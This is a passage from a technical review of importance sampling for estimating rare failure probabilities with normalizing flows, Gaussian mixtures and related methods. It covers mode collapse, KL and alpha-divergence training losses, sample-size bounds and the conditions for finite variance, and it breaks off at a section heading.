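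Squaring the weights makes the loss much more sensitive to failures that the proposal undersamples. In the example with the 90-to-10 split, the 59 failures on the left account for half of the total weight and 90% of the total squared weight. With a 99-to-1 split, about six failures on the left would account for 99% of the squared weight, and the gradient would depend on where those six happened to fall.

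Müller and colleagues found the squared weights hard to train with and had to cap the size of each gradient. Even with this cap, the chi-squared loss gave larger errors than the KL loss on every scene and error measure they tried, though its outliers were fewer and less extreme. The KL loss is the better choice for rendering, since the error measures average over all the pixels of an image. The choice is less clear for a failure probability, because the analyst has only one integral to estimate and a single extreme weight can ruin the estimate. The flows in that comparison also had only two dimensions, which described the direction in which a light ray leaves a surface.

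### FAMIS

Helal and Elvira use both KL divergences in FAMIS. The proposal is a mixture of N components. Component n starts as a Gaussian b_n with its own mean and covariance, and every component passes through the same RealNVP flow T:

q(x) = Σ αₙ qₙ(x), with qₙ(x) = bₙ(u)/|det J_T(u)| and u = T⁻¹(x).

The Gaussians can cover different failure modes while the flow learns the curvature the modes share. One inverse pass through T gives the density of all N components at x, and adding a component requires no further simulator runs.

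Each iteration of training has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws a batch, typically of 100 inputs, from Ψ(x) = (1 − ε)q(x) + επ₀(x), where π₀ is a broad Cauchy distribution, and runs the simulator on each input.
2. It computes the annealed target t(x) = (p(x)s(x))^(1/γ), with the sigmoid gate s and the temperature γ, and gives each sample a weight proportional to t(x)/Ψ(x), scaled so that the weights sum to one.
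3. It updates the mixture weights αₙ.
4. It takes one gradient step on the flow and on the means and covariances of the Gaussians.

Ψ is a defensive mixture, which reserves a share ε of each batch for a broad distribution that training cannot change. Helal and Elvira start ε between 0.3 and 0.5 and lower it to between 0.05 and 0.15. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that, at a scale of 1, a single coordinate lands beyond ±4 about 16% of the time, compared with 0.006% for a standard normal. In one dimension, a few defensive samples in every early batch would reach both tails of the two-sided example. In 100 dimensions, about 16 coordinates of every draw would land beyond ±4, where a Gaussian input density is negligible, so such draws are unlikely to reveal a failure mode that matters. A smaller scale reduces this problem but keeps samples closer to the center in each direction.

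The final estimate also leaves out the defensive part and uses samples from q alone. The defensive part therefore helps the flow find failure modes but does not limit the final weights. Müller and colleagues use a similar mixture of a flow and a conventional sampler in their renderer, but they train the flow on the density of the whole mixture, so that it concentrates on whatever the conventional sampler covers badly.

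For the mixture weights, FAMIS splits each sample among the components that could have produced it. The responsibility of component n for x is

rₙ(x) = αₙqₙ(x)/q(x),

and the new αₙ is the weighted sum of rₙ over the batch. If two components have equal mixture weights and the first is three times as dense at x, then 75% of the sample's weight counts towards the first and 25% towards the second. This gives less noisy updates than assigning the whole sample to one component. It is also the standard update for mixture weights in maximum-likelihood fitting, so this part of the algorithm follows the forward KL throughout. If the αₙ of some component falls to zero, its responsibilities are zero from then on and it cannot recover.

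The flow and the Gaussians train on a blend, (1 − β) times the reverse KL plus β times the forward KL, where β falls from 0.5 to 0.1. (This β is a mixing share and has nothing to do with the annealing power above.) The two gradients show what each part contributes. For a sample x from Ψ, they are, up to constants,

reverse: (q(x)/Ψ(x)) (1 + log(q(x)/t(x))) ∇log q(x)

forward: −(t(x)/Ψ(x)) ∇log q(x).

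*MadNIS* (2022) derives the reverse form for integrals in particle physics. If a defensive sample lands in a failure mode where q is almost zero, the factor q/Ψ makes its reverse term negligible, however much the mode contributes to P_f. The forward term has no such factor, so it raises the density in that mode. Once the components have reached the failure modes, the reverse term removes density where the target is small. This is why β falls, and it is consistent with the finding of Wang and colleagues only if the benefit of blending depends on the problem.

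### Why the repulsion acts only on the Gaussians

Several components can still settle on the same failure mode. FAMIS discourages this by rewarding components for being different from the mixture as a whole. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(qₙ‖q) = ½ KL(qₙ‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (qₙ + q)/2.

The algorithm sums this over the components, multiplies the sum by a chosen constant, and subtracts it from the loss.

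This term does not depend on the flow T. At any point x = T(u), the densities qₙ, q and m all contain the factor 1/|det J_T(u)|, which cancels in the ratios inside the logarithms. Changing the integration variable from x to u removes T from the rest of the integral, leaving the divergence between the Gaussian bₙ and the mixture of Gaussians Σ αₙbₙ. The exact divergence therefore has zero gradient with respect to the flow's networks. An estimate from 100 samples can have a nonzero gradient, but it is noise around zero.

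The repulsion can therefore keep the Gaussians apart in the base space, but it cannot control where the flow maps them. Two well-separated Gaussians can end up side by side in one failure mode with no loss of reward. The reward also stops growing once the components no longer overlap. For two equally weighted components, the sum of the divergences is then 0.43, however far apart they are. The repulsion can move a component out of a failure mode that another already occupies, but finding a new mode depends on the annealing and the defensive samples.

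### The coverage-first pipeline

Lorek and colleagues treat searching for failures and fitting a good proposal as separate steps. In each round of the search, they fit a Gaussian mixture to the elite samples, setting the levels as in the cross-entropy method, and move the old parameters only part of the way towards the new fit.

The main difference from the cross-entropy method is that every elite sample counts equally. In early rounds, importance weights can be so uneven that one sample determines the whole fit. Leaving out the weights avoids this, but the fitted mixture no longer estimates q*. With the 90-to-10 proposal, for example, an unweighted fit would stay close to a 90-to-10 split.

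Unweighted fitting can also stall. Suppose x is standard normal, the system fails when x ≥ 4, and each round fits a single Gaussian to the best 10% of samples, with full steps. The first fit has a mean of 1.76 and a standard deviation of 0.41. Every later round shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the mean moves less each time and never passes 2.98, even with unlimited samples. The weighted fit would reach the failure region in the fifth round, because its spread shrinks much more slowly.

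Lorek and colleagues prevent the collapse by setting a lower limit on the covariance of every component, normally half the covariance of p. The limit also gives the final mixture a finite variance. With this limit, the standard deviation in the example stays at 0.71 and the level passes 4 in the fourth round. A wide component can make it harder for the mixture to concentrate on a small region, so the algorithm temporarily lowers the limit when the levels stop advancing and restores it before the last refit. Lorek and colleagues also tried searching for failures by following the gradient of g from several starting points, but report that this could miss whole failure modes or diverge.

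The second stage uses the weights again. It draws samples from the search mixture, which now serves as q_old, and refits the mixture under either KL divergence, keeping the lower limit. The forward version uses the weighted likelihood. The reverse version needs a smooth gate. The algorithm sets the gate's width in proportion to the standard deviation of g among current samples, within fixed bounds, so the gate adapts to the scale of g, whereas NOFIS users have to choose τ by hand. Neither version needs derivatives of g, because both reweight fixed samples.

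The optional third stage trains a RealNVP flow with the refined mixture as its base density. The base already has components at the failure modes found so far, so the flow only has to adjust their shape. Its training samples are drawn from the same mixture and again weighted. Training starts steadily, but the flow learns nothing about a failure mode that the mixture missed. FAMIS trains the Gaussians and the flow together and keeps drawing defensive samples until the end, so a failure mode found late can still change the proposal. Lorek and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss modes and that a finite mixture may fit narrow or irregular regions poorly.

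### Autoencoders and moving particles

The weighted likelihood also works for models other than flows. *Variational autoencoder with weighted samples for high-dimensional non-parametric adaptive importance sampling* (Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and colleagues, 2023) uses a variational autoencoder, which generates x from a hidden variable z with far fewer dimensions. A decoder network maps z to the mean and variances of a Gaussian for x. The resulting density averages over all values of z, so it behaves like an infinite mixture of Gaussians.

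That average has no closed form, and training maximises a lower bound on the log-density instead:

log q(x) ≥ E[log q(x|z)] − KL(e(z|x)‖π(z)).

Here the expectation is over z drawn from e(z|x), a distribution given by a second network, the encoder, and π is the distribution of z when the model generates new samples. Demange-Chryst and colleagues multiply each sample's bound by its importance weight. The rest of the procedure is the multilevel cross-entropy method, with 10,000 simulator runs per round.

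When there are several failure modes, π needs several peaks. Demange-Chryst and colleagues build it from 75 components, each the encoder's output at a trainable artificial input. They initialize these inputs at stored samples, chosen with probability proportional to their weights, and first train the two networks to reproduce the data. Without a good initialization, the encoder can end up giving the same output for every x, and the model then cannot tell failure modes apart. These steps help but do not always suffice. On a ten-dimensional target with two peaks, the method found both in 72% of runs.

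The importance weights require an exact density, which the infinite mixture does not provide. Demange-Chryst and colleagues therefore draw 1,000 values of z once and keep them fixed, so the proposal becomes a mixture of 1,000 Gaussians whose density can be computed exactly.

Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation*, do without neural networks. They draw n particles from p and move each one by a small step x → x + ηφ(x), where η is the step size and

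φ(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ [k(xⱼ, x) ∇log t(xⱼ) + ∇k(xⱼ, x)].

The target t is the input density times a smooth gate. The kernel k(xⱼ, x) measures how close two points are, and both gradients are with respect to xⱼ. The first term moves particles towards higher values of the target, and the second pushes neighbouring particles apart. Among all directions of a given size that the kernel allows, φ lowers the reverse KL fastest. If the steps are small enough, each one is invertible, and the sequence is in effect a flow. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the moved particles and hence their importance weights.

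This method belongs with variational training because ∇log t contains the derivative of g. The gate is also very steep. Far from failure, its logarithm falls as fast as that of an exponential gate with τ of about 1,800, whereas Gibson and colleagues used a τ of 100. Ehre and colleagues choose the step size adaptively to balance speed against stability. Their method repels particles from each other in the input space, whereas FAMIS repels Gaussians from each other in the base space. If the kernel fades with distance, particles in two distant failure modes barely affect each other, so the repulsion does little to correct an uneven split of particles between the modes.

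### What the user has to supply

The methods differ in how much the user must decide before seeing any failures.

| Method | Path to the failure region | Size of the proposal | Derivative of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOFIS | All levels, gate steepness | Layers per level | Needed |
| Wang and colleagues | Threshold for the effective sample size; the schedule then sets itself | One flow architecture | Not needed |
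| FAMIS (Helal and Elvira) | Schedules for level, gate sharpness, temperature, defensive share and KL blend | Number of Gaussians, repulsion strength | Not needed |
| Coverage-first (Lorek and colleagues) | Elite share, fraction of each parameter step | Number of Gaussians | Not needed |
| Weighted autoencoder (Demange-Chryst and colleagues) | Elite share | Dimension of z, number of artificial inputs | Not needed |
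| Stein particles (Ehre and colleagues) | Gate width and position | Number of particles, kernel | Needed |

An elite share carries over between problems more easily than a level. If an engineer measures g in millimetres instead of metres, the best 10% of samples stay the same, but the starting level of 5 and the range for the gate sharpness that Helal and Elvira suggest would mean something quite different. In the two-disc example, g is 27.9 at the origin and the event {g ≤ 5} has a probability of only about 0.002, so a FAMIS user would probably have to start at a higher level or rely heavily on the tempering and the defensive samples.

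The number of components is harder to set by rule. Helal and Elvira present FAMIS as needing no prior knowledge of the number of failure modes, yet their advice on choosing N is easy to follow only if that number is known. They suggest one component for a nearly unimodal region, more for a highly disconnected one, and fewer when batches are small. Lorek and colleagues use 16 components even on a problem with two failure modes. Using more components gives some protection against missing a mode, but in high dimensions their full covariance matrices have many entries to estimate. With 100 inputs, 16 components have 80,800 separate covariance entries, all of which must be estimated from the elite samples.

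With the autoencoder, one chooses the dimension of z instead. Demange-Chryst and colleagues note that a small dimension leaves fewer parameters to estimate but may lose part of the structure of the failure region. They used two dimensions for reliability problems with 100 and 200 inputs, and eight for a single-peaked target with 20 inputs.

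## What the mathematics says about missed failure modes

A trained proposal can miss a failure mode because its family is too restricted to represent q*, or because its training samples never reach the mode. A more flexible flow can fix the first problem but does not help with the second.

### An example with two unequal tails

Suppose x is standard normal and the system fails when x is above 4.5 or below −4. The right tail has probability 3.40 × 10⁻⁶ and the left tail 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, so the failure probability P_f is 3.51 × 10⁻⁵. About 90% of it is in the left tail.

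If the proposal q is the input density restricted to the right tail and rescaled, every sample is a failure with weight 3.40 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is therefore 3.40 × 10⁻⁶ for any number of samples, about a tenth of the true probability. The sample variance is zero and the effective sample size equals the number of samples, as they would under q* itself. The reverse KL is also small. It equals ln(10.3) ≈ 2.33, because q is 10.3 times as large as q* throughout the right tail, where all the samples fall.

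This estimator is biased because q is zero on the left. A flow with a Gaussian base density is positive everywhere, so a fairer example gives the left tail a small share λ = 10⁻⁶ of the proposal, spread in proportion to p, and leaves the rest on the right. The estimator is now unbiased, but with N = 10⁴ samples the expected number on the left is 0.01, and 99% of runs draw none there. These runs give the same low estimate as before, again with zero sample variance. In most of the other runs, one sample lands on the left with a weight of 31.7 and raises the estimate to 3.2 × 10⁻³, about 90 times P_f. The effective sample size in such a run drops from 10,000 to about 1, so the analyst can see that something is wrong.

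*Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a definition for flows in particle physics. It counts a point as dropped if the ratio of the flow's density to the target density is below a threshold δ. If the dropped points have probability m under the target, then N samples miss all of them with probability at least roughly 1 − δNm. Here the ratio on the left is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and m is 0.903, which again gives a 99% probability of missing them all. The definition uses a ratio because a threshold on the flow's density alone would also count regions where the target has low density, even if the flow matched the target exactly.

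### A restricted family

If the family contains q*, exactly minimising either KL divergence gives q*. The distinction between "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" matters when the family doesn't contain q*.

A single Gaussian is such a family. In the example, the Gaussian with the smallest forward KL has mean −3.36 and standard deviation 2.65. It puts about 40% of its samples in the left tail and 0.15% in the right, so about 15 of every 10,000 samples fall in the right tail.

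With the exponential gate at τ = 10 and g defined as the distance to the nearest failure, the broad Gaussian has a reverse KL loss of 19.7, of which 12 is the penalty for safe samples. A narrow Gaussian centred at −4.05 with standard deviation 0.25 has a loss of 9.9. This loss is close to the lowest a single Gaussian can reach, but the narrow Gaussian will practically never produce a sample above 4.5. These losses contain no sampling error, so larger batches would not change the result.

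Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, study a different restriction, in which the proposal must treat all the coordinates of x as independent. For targets made of well-separated components, they bound the mass that any reverse-KL minimiser gives to each component. Whether the minimiser collapses depends heavily on the components' relative positions.

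Position matters in the two-disc problem from the NOFIS experiments because the discs lie on a diagonal, at (3.8, 3.8) and (−3.8, −3.8). If a proposal with independent coordinates covers both discs evenly, each coordinate must be near 3.8 half the time and near −3.8 the other half. Half of the samples then land in the other two corners, where the system is safe. Covering a single disc avoids this and adds only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the reverse KL. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both discs lie on one axis, and the proposal can cover both without putting half its samples in safe regions. Sheng and colleagues therefore add a trainable rotation to the proposal, which improved coverage in their numerical tests.

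### Training samples that never reach a mode

Coupling flows do not have to keep coordinates independent, and they can represent targets with two modes quite well. They can still lose a mode in training, as the gradients in the two-tail example show. Let a single trainable number θ set the share on the left, with λ = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The exact gradients with respect to θ are

reverse KL: λ(1 − λ) [ln(λ/(1 − λ)) − ln(0.903/0.097)]

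forward KL: λ − 0.903.

Both gradients are negative when λ is too small, so gradient descent raises λ in either case. But at λ = 10⁻⁶ the reverse KL gradient is only −0.000016, while the forward KL gradient is −0.90. The reverse KL weights each region by the proposal's probability there, so a region the proposal rarely samples has almost no effect on the gradient.

The forward KL looks much safer. Vaitl, Nicoli and colleagues (2022) recommend it in *Gradients should stay on Path* because it heavily penalises mode collapse. To estimate its gradient without samples from the target, they reweight the flow's own samples, as in the weighted likelihood above. The reweighted average is exact if q is positive wherever q* is.

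When the gradient is estimated from batches of 10⁴ samples, 99% of batches contain nothing from the left tail. Their estimated gradient is about +10⁻⁷, which is far too small and has the wrong sign, so the update lowers λ slightly. A batch with one sample from the left tail gives a gradient of about −90, which is a hundred times too large. The average over all batches is correct, but hardly any batch gives a useful update.

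Scaling the weights to sum to one does not fix this. A batch that misses the left tail still contains no information about it, and in a batch with one sample there, that sample carries 99.9% of the total weight. A flow fitted closely to such a batch would move nearly all its density towards one point. A forward KL reweighted from the current proposal therefore has the same weakness as the reverse KL.

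Vaitl and colleagues also propose a less noisy gradient estimate, the path gradient, which differentiates log(q/q*) only through the position of each sample and leaves out a term that averages to zero. When q equals q*, the logarithm is zero everywhere, so the path gradient vanishes at every sample and the optimiser can settle. When q covers only the right tail, the logarithm is 2.33 everywhere in that tail. This is also constant, so the optimiser gets the same zero gradient as it would from a perfect fit. Path gradients did reduce mode collapse in their experiments, which is possible while the flow still draws samples from every mode.

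### How far apart the modes can be

Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, worked out when collapse occurs in a simple case. The target is a mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians on opposite sides of the origin, each centred at distance R from it. The proposal is also a mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians, so the proposal family contains the target and collapse cannot result from a restricted family. Their equations describe gradient descent on the exact reverse KL, without batch noise.

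In the first case, the mixture weights are fixed at the correct values and only the means are trained. Below a critical value of R, every collapsed state is unstable and training finds the target. Above it, a stable state appears with both means on the same side, and the outcome depends on the starting point.

The entropy term in the KL divergence pushes the means of the two components apart, but this repulsion fades exponentially once the components stop overlapping. The other term moves each mean uphill on the target's log-density, usually toward the nearer mode, even if the other component is already there.

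This gets worse as the number of dimensions D grows. In high dimensions, random starting points are almost at right angles to the line between the modes, so both means begin close to the midpoint along that line. If the modes have unequal weights, the boundary between their basins of attraction shifts towards the lighter mode, and both means tend to start on the heavier mode's side. Soletskyi and colleagues find a reasonable chance of starting on different sides only when D is at most of order R⁴. When D is within that limit, restarting with another random seed is a simple remedy.

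Training the mixture weights as well leads to another kind of collapse. Both means first turn towards the same mode. When one arrives, the other component's weight shrinks, and that component nearly stops because its speed is proportional to its weight. For moderate R it eventually recovers, after a time of order e^(R²), which grows from about 55 at R = 2 to about 9 million at R = 4. For larger R it does not recover.

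RealNVP flows behaved similarly. In two dimensions, one flow found both modes at R = 2.5 and another lost one at R = 3.1. The critical separation fell as the dimension rose. A base density with two peaks, as in the two-slit example of Gibson and colleagues, helped. With it, training avoided collapse for some random seeds at any separation, in every dimension tried, up to 128.

Failure modes can be much further apart in these units. In the two-tail example, the means of the failures in each tail are 8.9 apart, and each tail has a standard deviation of about 0.2, which corresponds to an R of more than 20. This comparison is rough because the tails are not Gaussian, but it suggests that a flow aimed directly at the final event is unlikely to find a second mode by itself.

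### Slow annealing and broad starts

A proposal that starts broad enough to cover both modes can still miss one after training. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié, 2026) shows this for the same kind of target in 512 dimensions, with R = 3 and 80% of the probability in one mode. Both components started very broad but collapsed onto the same mode, whether the variances were trained along with the means or kept fixed at their large initial values.

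Annealing worked where a broad start had failed. It raises the target to a power β that increases slowly from a small value β₀ to 1, as in the method of Wang and colleagues. The equations of Fogliani and colleagues divide the repulsion between the components by β times their variance. A broad start at β = 1 makes this product large, which weakens the repulsion. Annealing keeps the variance close to 1/β, so the product stays near 1 and the components have time to move apart.

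Fogliani and colleagues also derive the probability of collapse. If β rises by a constant factor per unit of time and reaches 1 at time T, it is approximately

erf(b √D e^(−I)),

where erf is the error function and

b = ln(h/(1 − h))/(2R²)

I = √(2/π) (√(1 − c)/c) (0.92 − R√β₀), with c = ln(1/β₀)/T.

Here h is the share of the heavier mode and b is the resulting shift of the boundary between the two areas of attraction. The annealing rate is c, which must be below 1, and I measures how far the components separate before the target becomes too sharp. The constant 0.92 comes from a fit to the experiments.

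With β₀ = 1/90, the formula gives a collapse probability of 73% for an annealing phase of 200 updates, 17% for 500 and 1% for 1,000. With 500 updates, starting a hundred times hotter raises the collapse probability from 17% to 40%, because β has to rise too fast. Fogliani and colleagues therefore advise lengthening the annealing when raising the starting temperature. They found the same trade-off in 128 dimensions with RealNVP flows, on two-mode and five-mode targets.

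All these targets are mixtures of Gaussians, whose log-density leads smoothly towards the modes, but a simulator's g may not. The formula also applies to a target raised to a power, which is closer to the tempering in FAMIS than to the levels of NOFIS. The general advice to go slowly probably still applies, but the percentages do not.

### How many samples a proposal needs

Training may leave some probability on every mode and still leave too little. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2018, relate the necessary number of samples to the forward KL. Write L for KL(q*‖q) and ρ(x) = q*(x)/q(x) for the importance weight divided by P_f. If N = exp(L + t) with t ≥ 0, then

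E|P̂/P_f − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2 √Pr(ln ρ > L + t/2),

where the probability Pr is for inputs drawn from q*. Conversely, if N = exp(L − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1

Pr(P̂/P_f ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + Pr(ln ρ ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

On the left of this second line, Pr is the probability over samples drawn from the proposal. Together, the bounds mean that about exp(L) samples are necessary and sufficient, on a logarithmic scale, provided that ln ρ stays close to its mean L under q*.

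In the two-tail example with λ = 10⁻⁶, L is about 12.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and exp(L) is about 190,000. But the condition on ln ρ holds poorly, since ln ρ takes only two values, −2.3 on the right and 13.7 on the left, with a standard deviation of 4.7. Changing the exponent by 4.7 changes the sample size by a factor of about 110, so 190,000 is only a rough guide. With 190,000 samples, 83% of runs still draw nothing from the left tail.

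The first bound requires about 1.9 billion samples for an average relative error of 10%, though Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to make their bounds tight. The variance formula gives 82 million samples for a coefficient of variation of 10%. Plain Monte Carlo needs 2.9 million for the same precision, so in this example the analyst would do better to discard the trained proposal and sample from p.

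Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, close the gap between the two bounds. They consider sequences of problems in which the event may become rarer, and prove that P̂/P_f converges to 1 if and only if ρ(x)/N converges to zero for x drawn from q*. Although the result concerns sequences, it also gives a better idea of how large N must be in a single example. On the left, where 90% of q* lies, ρ is about 900,000, so N has to be well above that.

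They also prove that the proportion of failures among the proposal's samples is at least exp(−L), so a small forward KL guarantees a reasonable number of failures. The reverse does not hold. Beh and colleagues show that the expected number of failures can grow without limit while the estimate fails to converge. In the two-tail example, every sample is a failure.

With only one failure direction, the forward KL can stay small. If the system fails beyond a flat boundary and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the forward KL of the best Gaussian proposal tends to ½ ln(2π/e) ≈ 0.42 as the event becomes rarer. The exponential of this limit is only about 1.5, although thin tails can still give estimates from such a proposal infinite variance. Beh and colleagues do not know whether failure regions of other shapes allow a similar improvement over plain Monte Carlo.

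### Why the sample variance cannot settle the matter

The analyst does not know q* and so cannot compute L. The usual practice is to estimate the variance from the same samples and stop sampling when the estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this is unsound in general. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size, depending only on ε, at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The same sample size works for every pair of target and proposal and every integrand of bounded size. Since some pairs need far more samples than others, a test that every pair is likely to pass at the same sample size does not show whether the estimate has converged.

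The proof is mostly of conceptual value, because at ε = 0.1 the upper limit on that sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³. The theorem also covers only the plain variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis have no proof for versions that divide by an estimate from the same samples, such as the coefficient of variation that engineers usually report. The two-tail example shows that this coefficient can fail too, since it is zero in 99% of runs of 10,000 samples, while the true value is about 900%.

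The effective sample size is no better at revealing a missed mode. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes the well-known result that, for large samples, it is close to N/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. In the example, this formula gives 0.012 for N = 10,000, but the value computed from the samples is 10,000 in 99% of runs. The weights in those runs are all equal, so an estimate of the forward KL would be zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis expect this kind of problem with any diagnostic that is itself an importance sampling estimate.

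They suggest a different test, based on the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights. The analyst averages this ratio over repeated runs and accepts the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. The test worked well in several of their examples, but they also construct one in which it fails because a single point has about half of the target's probability and the proposal rarely draws it.

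The two-tail example is of this type. Most runs of 10,000 samples give a ratio of 0.0001, and the few runs with a hit in the left tail give about 1. The true average is almost exactly 0.01, but discovering this requires a run with a hit. With 30 repetitions, there is a 74% chance that none of the runs has a hit, in which case the test passes easily.

### The chi-squared and alpha-divergences

The chi-squared divergence, which Müller and colleagues tried as a training loss, belongs to the same family as the two KL divergences, the α-divergences:

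D_α(q*‖q) = (1/(α(α − 1))) (∫ q*(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx − 1).

As α approaches 0 this becomes the reverse KL, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the forward KL. At α = 2 it is half the chi-squared divergence. Larger values of α penalise undersampled failures more heavily. The table gives four members of the family for different values of λ, the share of the proposal on the left, which should be 0.903.

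| Share on the left, λ | Reverse KL | α = ½ | Forward KL | Chi-squared | Samples for 10% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 2.75 | infinite | infinite | no number suffices |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.33 | 2.75 | 12.2 | 816,000 | 82 million |
| 0.01 | 2.26 | 2.38 | 3.84 | 80.6 | 8,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 65 |

Raising λ from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01 cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about 10,000 but lowers the reverse KL by only 3%. The α-divergence with α = ½ is not much more sensitive. The forward KL shows the improvement clearly, and the chi-squared divergence changes in proportion to the number of samples needed.

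The KL and chi-squared divergences also correspond to different standards of accuracy. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the average absolute error may still be moderate when the mean squared error is infinite, if the sample is large enough for the given KL divergence. It adds that one can meet a sample-size requirement by drawing more samples or by reducing the divergence, for example through tempering.

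The table contains exact values, but training has to estimate them from samples. An unbiased gradient estimate for α above 0 multiplies each sample's contribution by ρ(x)^α. In the example, a batch of 10,000 samples that misses the left tail contains no large values of ρ, whatever the value of α. With the chi-squared loss, a sample from that tail would produce a larger gradient, but such samples would be just as rare.

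High dimension also makes estimation harder, even when the proposal misses no mode. If the target and the proposal are Gaussians with identity covariance in 100 dimensions, and their means differ by 0.5 in every coordinate, then estimating the average of ρ^α to 10% precision takes about 100(e^(25α²) − 1) samples from the proposal. This is about 5,400 for α = 0.4 and 7 × 10¹² for α = 1. These numbers are large because the density ratio ρ is a product of 100 factors, one per coordinate, and small fluctuations in each factor multiply.

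*On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization* (2020) examines the gradients and similarly finds that, for any α other than 0, unbiased methods often need impractically large amounts of computation in high dimensions. The paper attributes this to an extremely low signal-to-noise ratio, which can occur even when the gradient's variance is not high, because the gradient itself may be even smaller. In its experiments, even simple problems became too hard at around 100 dimensions, or at α of about 0.4.

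The result covers only unbiased gradient estimates. Scaling the weights to sum to one or capping the largest ones adds some bias but reduces noise, and training can then succeed where an unbiased method fails. But these changes only affect how much each drawn sample counts, so the search still has to reach every failure mode.

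## What the mathematics says about tails and disconnected regions

A proposal can draw samples in every failure mode and still give an estimator with infinite variance. The variance depends on the integral of p(x)²/q(x) over the failure region, and many failure regions are unbounded. For example, a beam that breaks under a certain load also breaks under every larger load. If q falls off much faster than p as the load increases, the integral diverges, even though failures at such extreme loads contribute almost nothing to P_f.

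### How wide a Gaussian proposal must be

Suppose x is standard normal, the system fails when x ≥ 4, and the proposal is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Dividing the two densities gives

p(x)²/q(x) = C exp[(1/(2σ²) − 1)x² − μx/σ²],

where C does not depend on x. Far out, the x² term dominates. If σ² is above 1/2, its coefficient is negative and the integral is finite. If σ² is below 1/2, the coefficient is positive, so the integrand grows without limit and the variance is infinite. At exactly 1/2 the x² term disappears, and the integral from 4 to infinity is finite only if μ is positive.

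This condition does not depend on the level 4. It applies because the failure region extends to infinity. On a bounded region, such as the two discs from the NOFIS experiments, p²/q is bounded, so the estimate has finite variance under every Gaussian proposal.

Lorek and colleagues derive the Gaussians that minimize the forward and reverse KL divergences for this event. With σ² fixed at 1, both have a mean near 4.2, and the estimate needs about 450 runs for 10% precision. When σ² is optimized too, the forward KL gives 0.0467 and the reverse KL, with a logistic gate, gives 0.4306. Both are below 1/2, so the estimate has infinite variance. The reverse KL figure seems to come from a wider gate than the paper states. At the stated width of 0.1, the paper's optimality conditions give a σ² of about 0.08, which also makes the estimate's variance infinite, while 0.4306 fits a width of about 0.25.

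With the forward KL Gaussian as the proposal, p²/q starts to rise at x = 4.66, two standard deviations above the proposal's mean, where some samples land. Even so, a typical run of 10,000 samples estimates P_f to within about 2%. Its observed coefficient of variation is just under 1%, compared with 2.1% for the unit-variance Gaussian. But about one run in 55,000 draws a sample above 5.5, and that sample alone raises the estimate to more than seven times P_f.

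For the Gaussian with σ² = 0.4306, p²/q starts to rise only beyond x = 23.6. This is 31 standard deviations above the proposal's mean, so no run will draw a sample there. In practice, this proposal behaves like one that needs about 760 runs for 10% precision. Infinite variance is a warning sign, but its practical effect depends on where p²/q starts to rise.

The forward KL does not indicate the problem. It is only about 0.38 for the narrow Gaussian, close to the limit of 0.42 that Beh and colleagues derived for a flat boundary.

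### Covariance collapse and a guarantee for mixtures

The forward KL Gaussian has the same covariance as the failures, so if the failures' variance in some direction shrinks to zero as the event becomes rarer, the Gaussian's smallest variance does too. Lorek and colleagues call this covariance collapse. In one dimension, the variance is 0.047 for failures above 4 and 0.024 for failures above 6.

The forward KL Gaussian's variance can be too small even when the event is not rare. Inputs above 0 make up half of all inputs, and their variance is 0.36, so the Gaussian for that event also gives an estimate with infinite variance. For this event, p²/q starts to rise 3.5 standard deviations above the proposal's mean. For rarer events, it starts to rise closer to where most samples fall.

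Their main theorem covers Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ and a Gaussian mixture proposal with component covariances Σₖ. The estimator has finite variance if Σₖ − ½Σ is positive definite for every k, meaning that every component has more than half the variance of the inputs in every direction.

The proof is short. A mixture is at least as large as any one of its weighted terms, so q ≥ πₖqₖ and

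∫ I(x) p(x)²/q(x) dx ≤ (1/πₖ) ∫ p(x)²/qₖ(x) dx.

The integral on the right is finite by the same argument as in one dimension. Lorek and colleagues credit Owen with the factor of one half in simpler Gaussian cases, and they extend it to mixtures and enforce it during training.

The proof uses only one component, so one wide component is enough and the others can be arbitrarily narrow. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. It is imposed on every component because it can then be checked without knowing the shape of the failure region.

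The theorem guarantees that the variance is finite, but it can still be very large. The unit-variance Gaussian centered at 4.23 meets the condition, but it almost never samples the left tail of |x| > 4, so 10% precision would take about 9 × 10¹⁷ runs.

The inequality is also strict. Lorek and colleagues write each covariance as LₖLₖᵀ + ½Σ, which satisfies the inequality only if LₖLₖᵀ has full rank, so they say users have to check the final mixture. A factor slightly above ½ would make this check unnecessary.

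The lower limit on the covariance also makes the final estimate less efficient. When failure means x ≥ 4, the best Gaussian with σ² = 1/2 has its mean at 4.12 and needs about 290 runs for 10% precision. If failure requires two independent inputs to both exceed 4, about 1,400 runs are needed, and with three inputs, about 5,800.

### The tails of a flow

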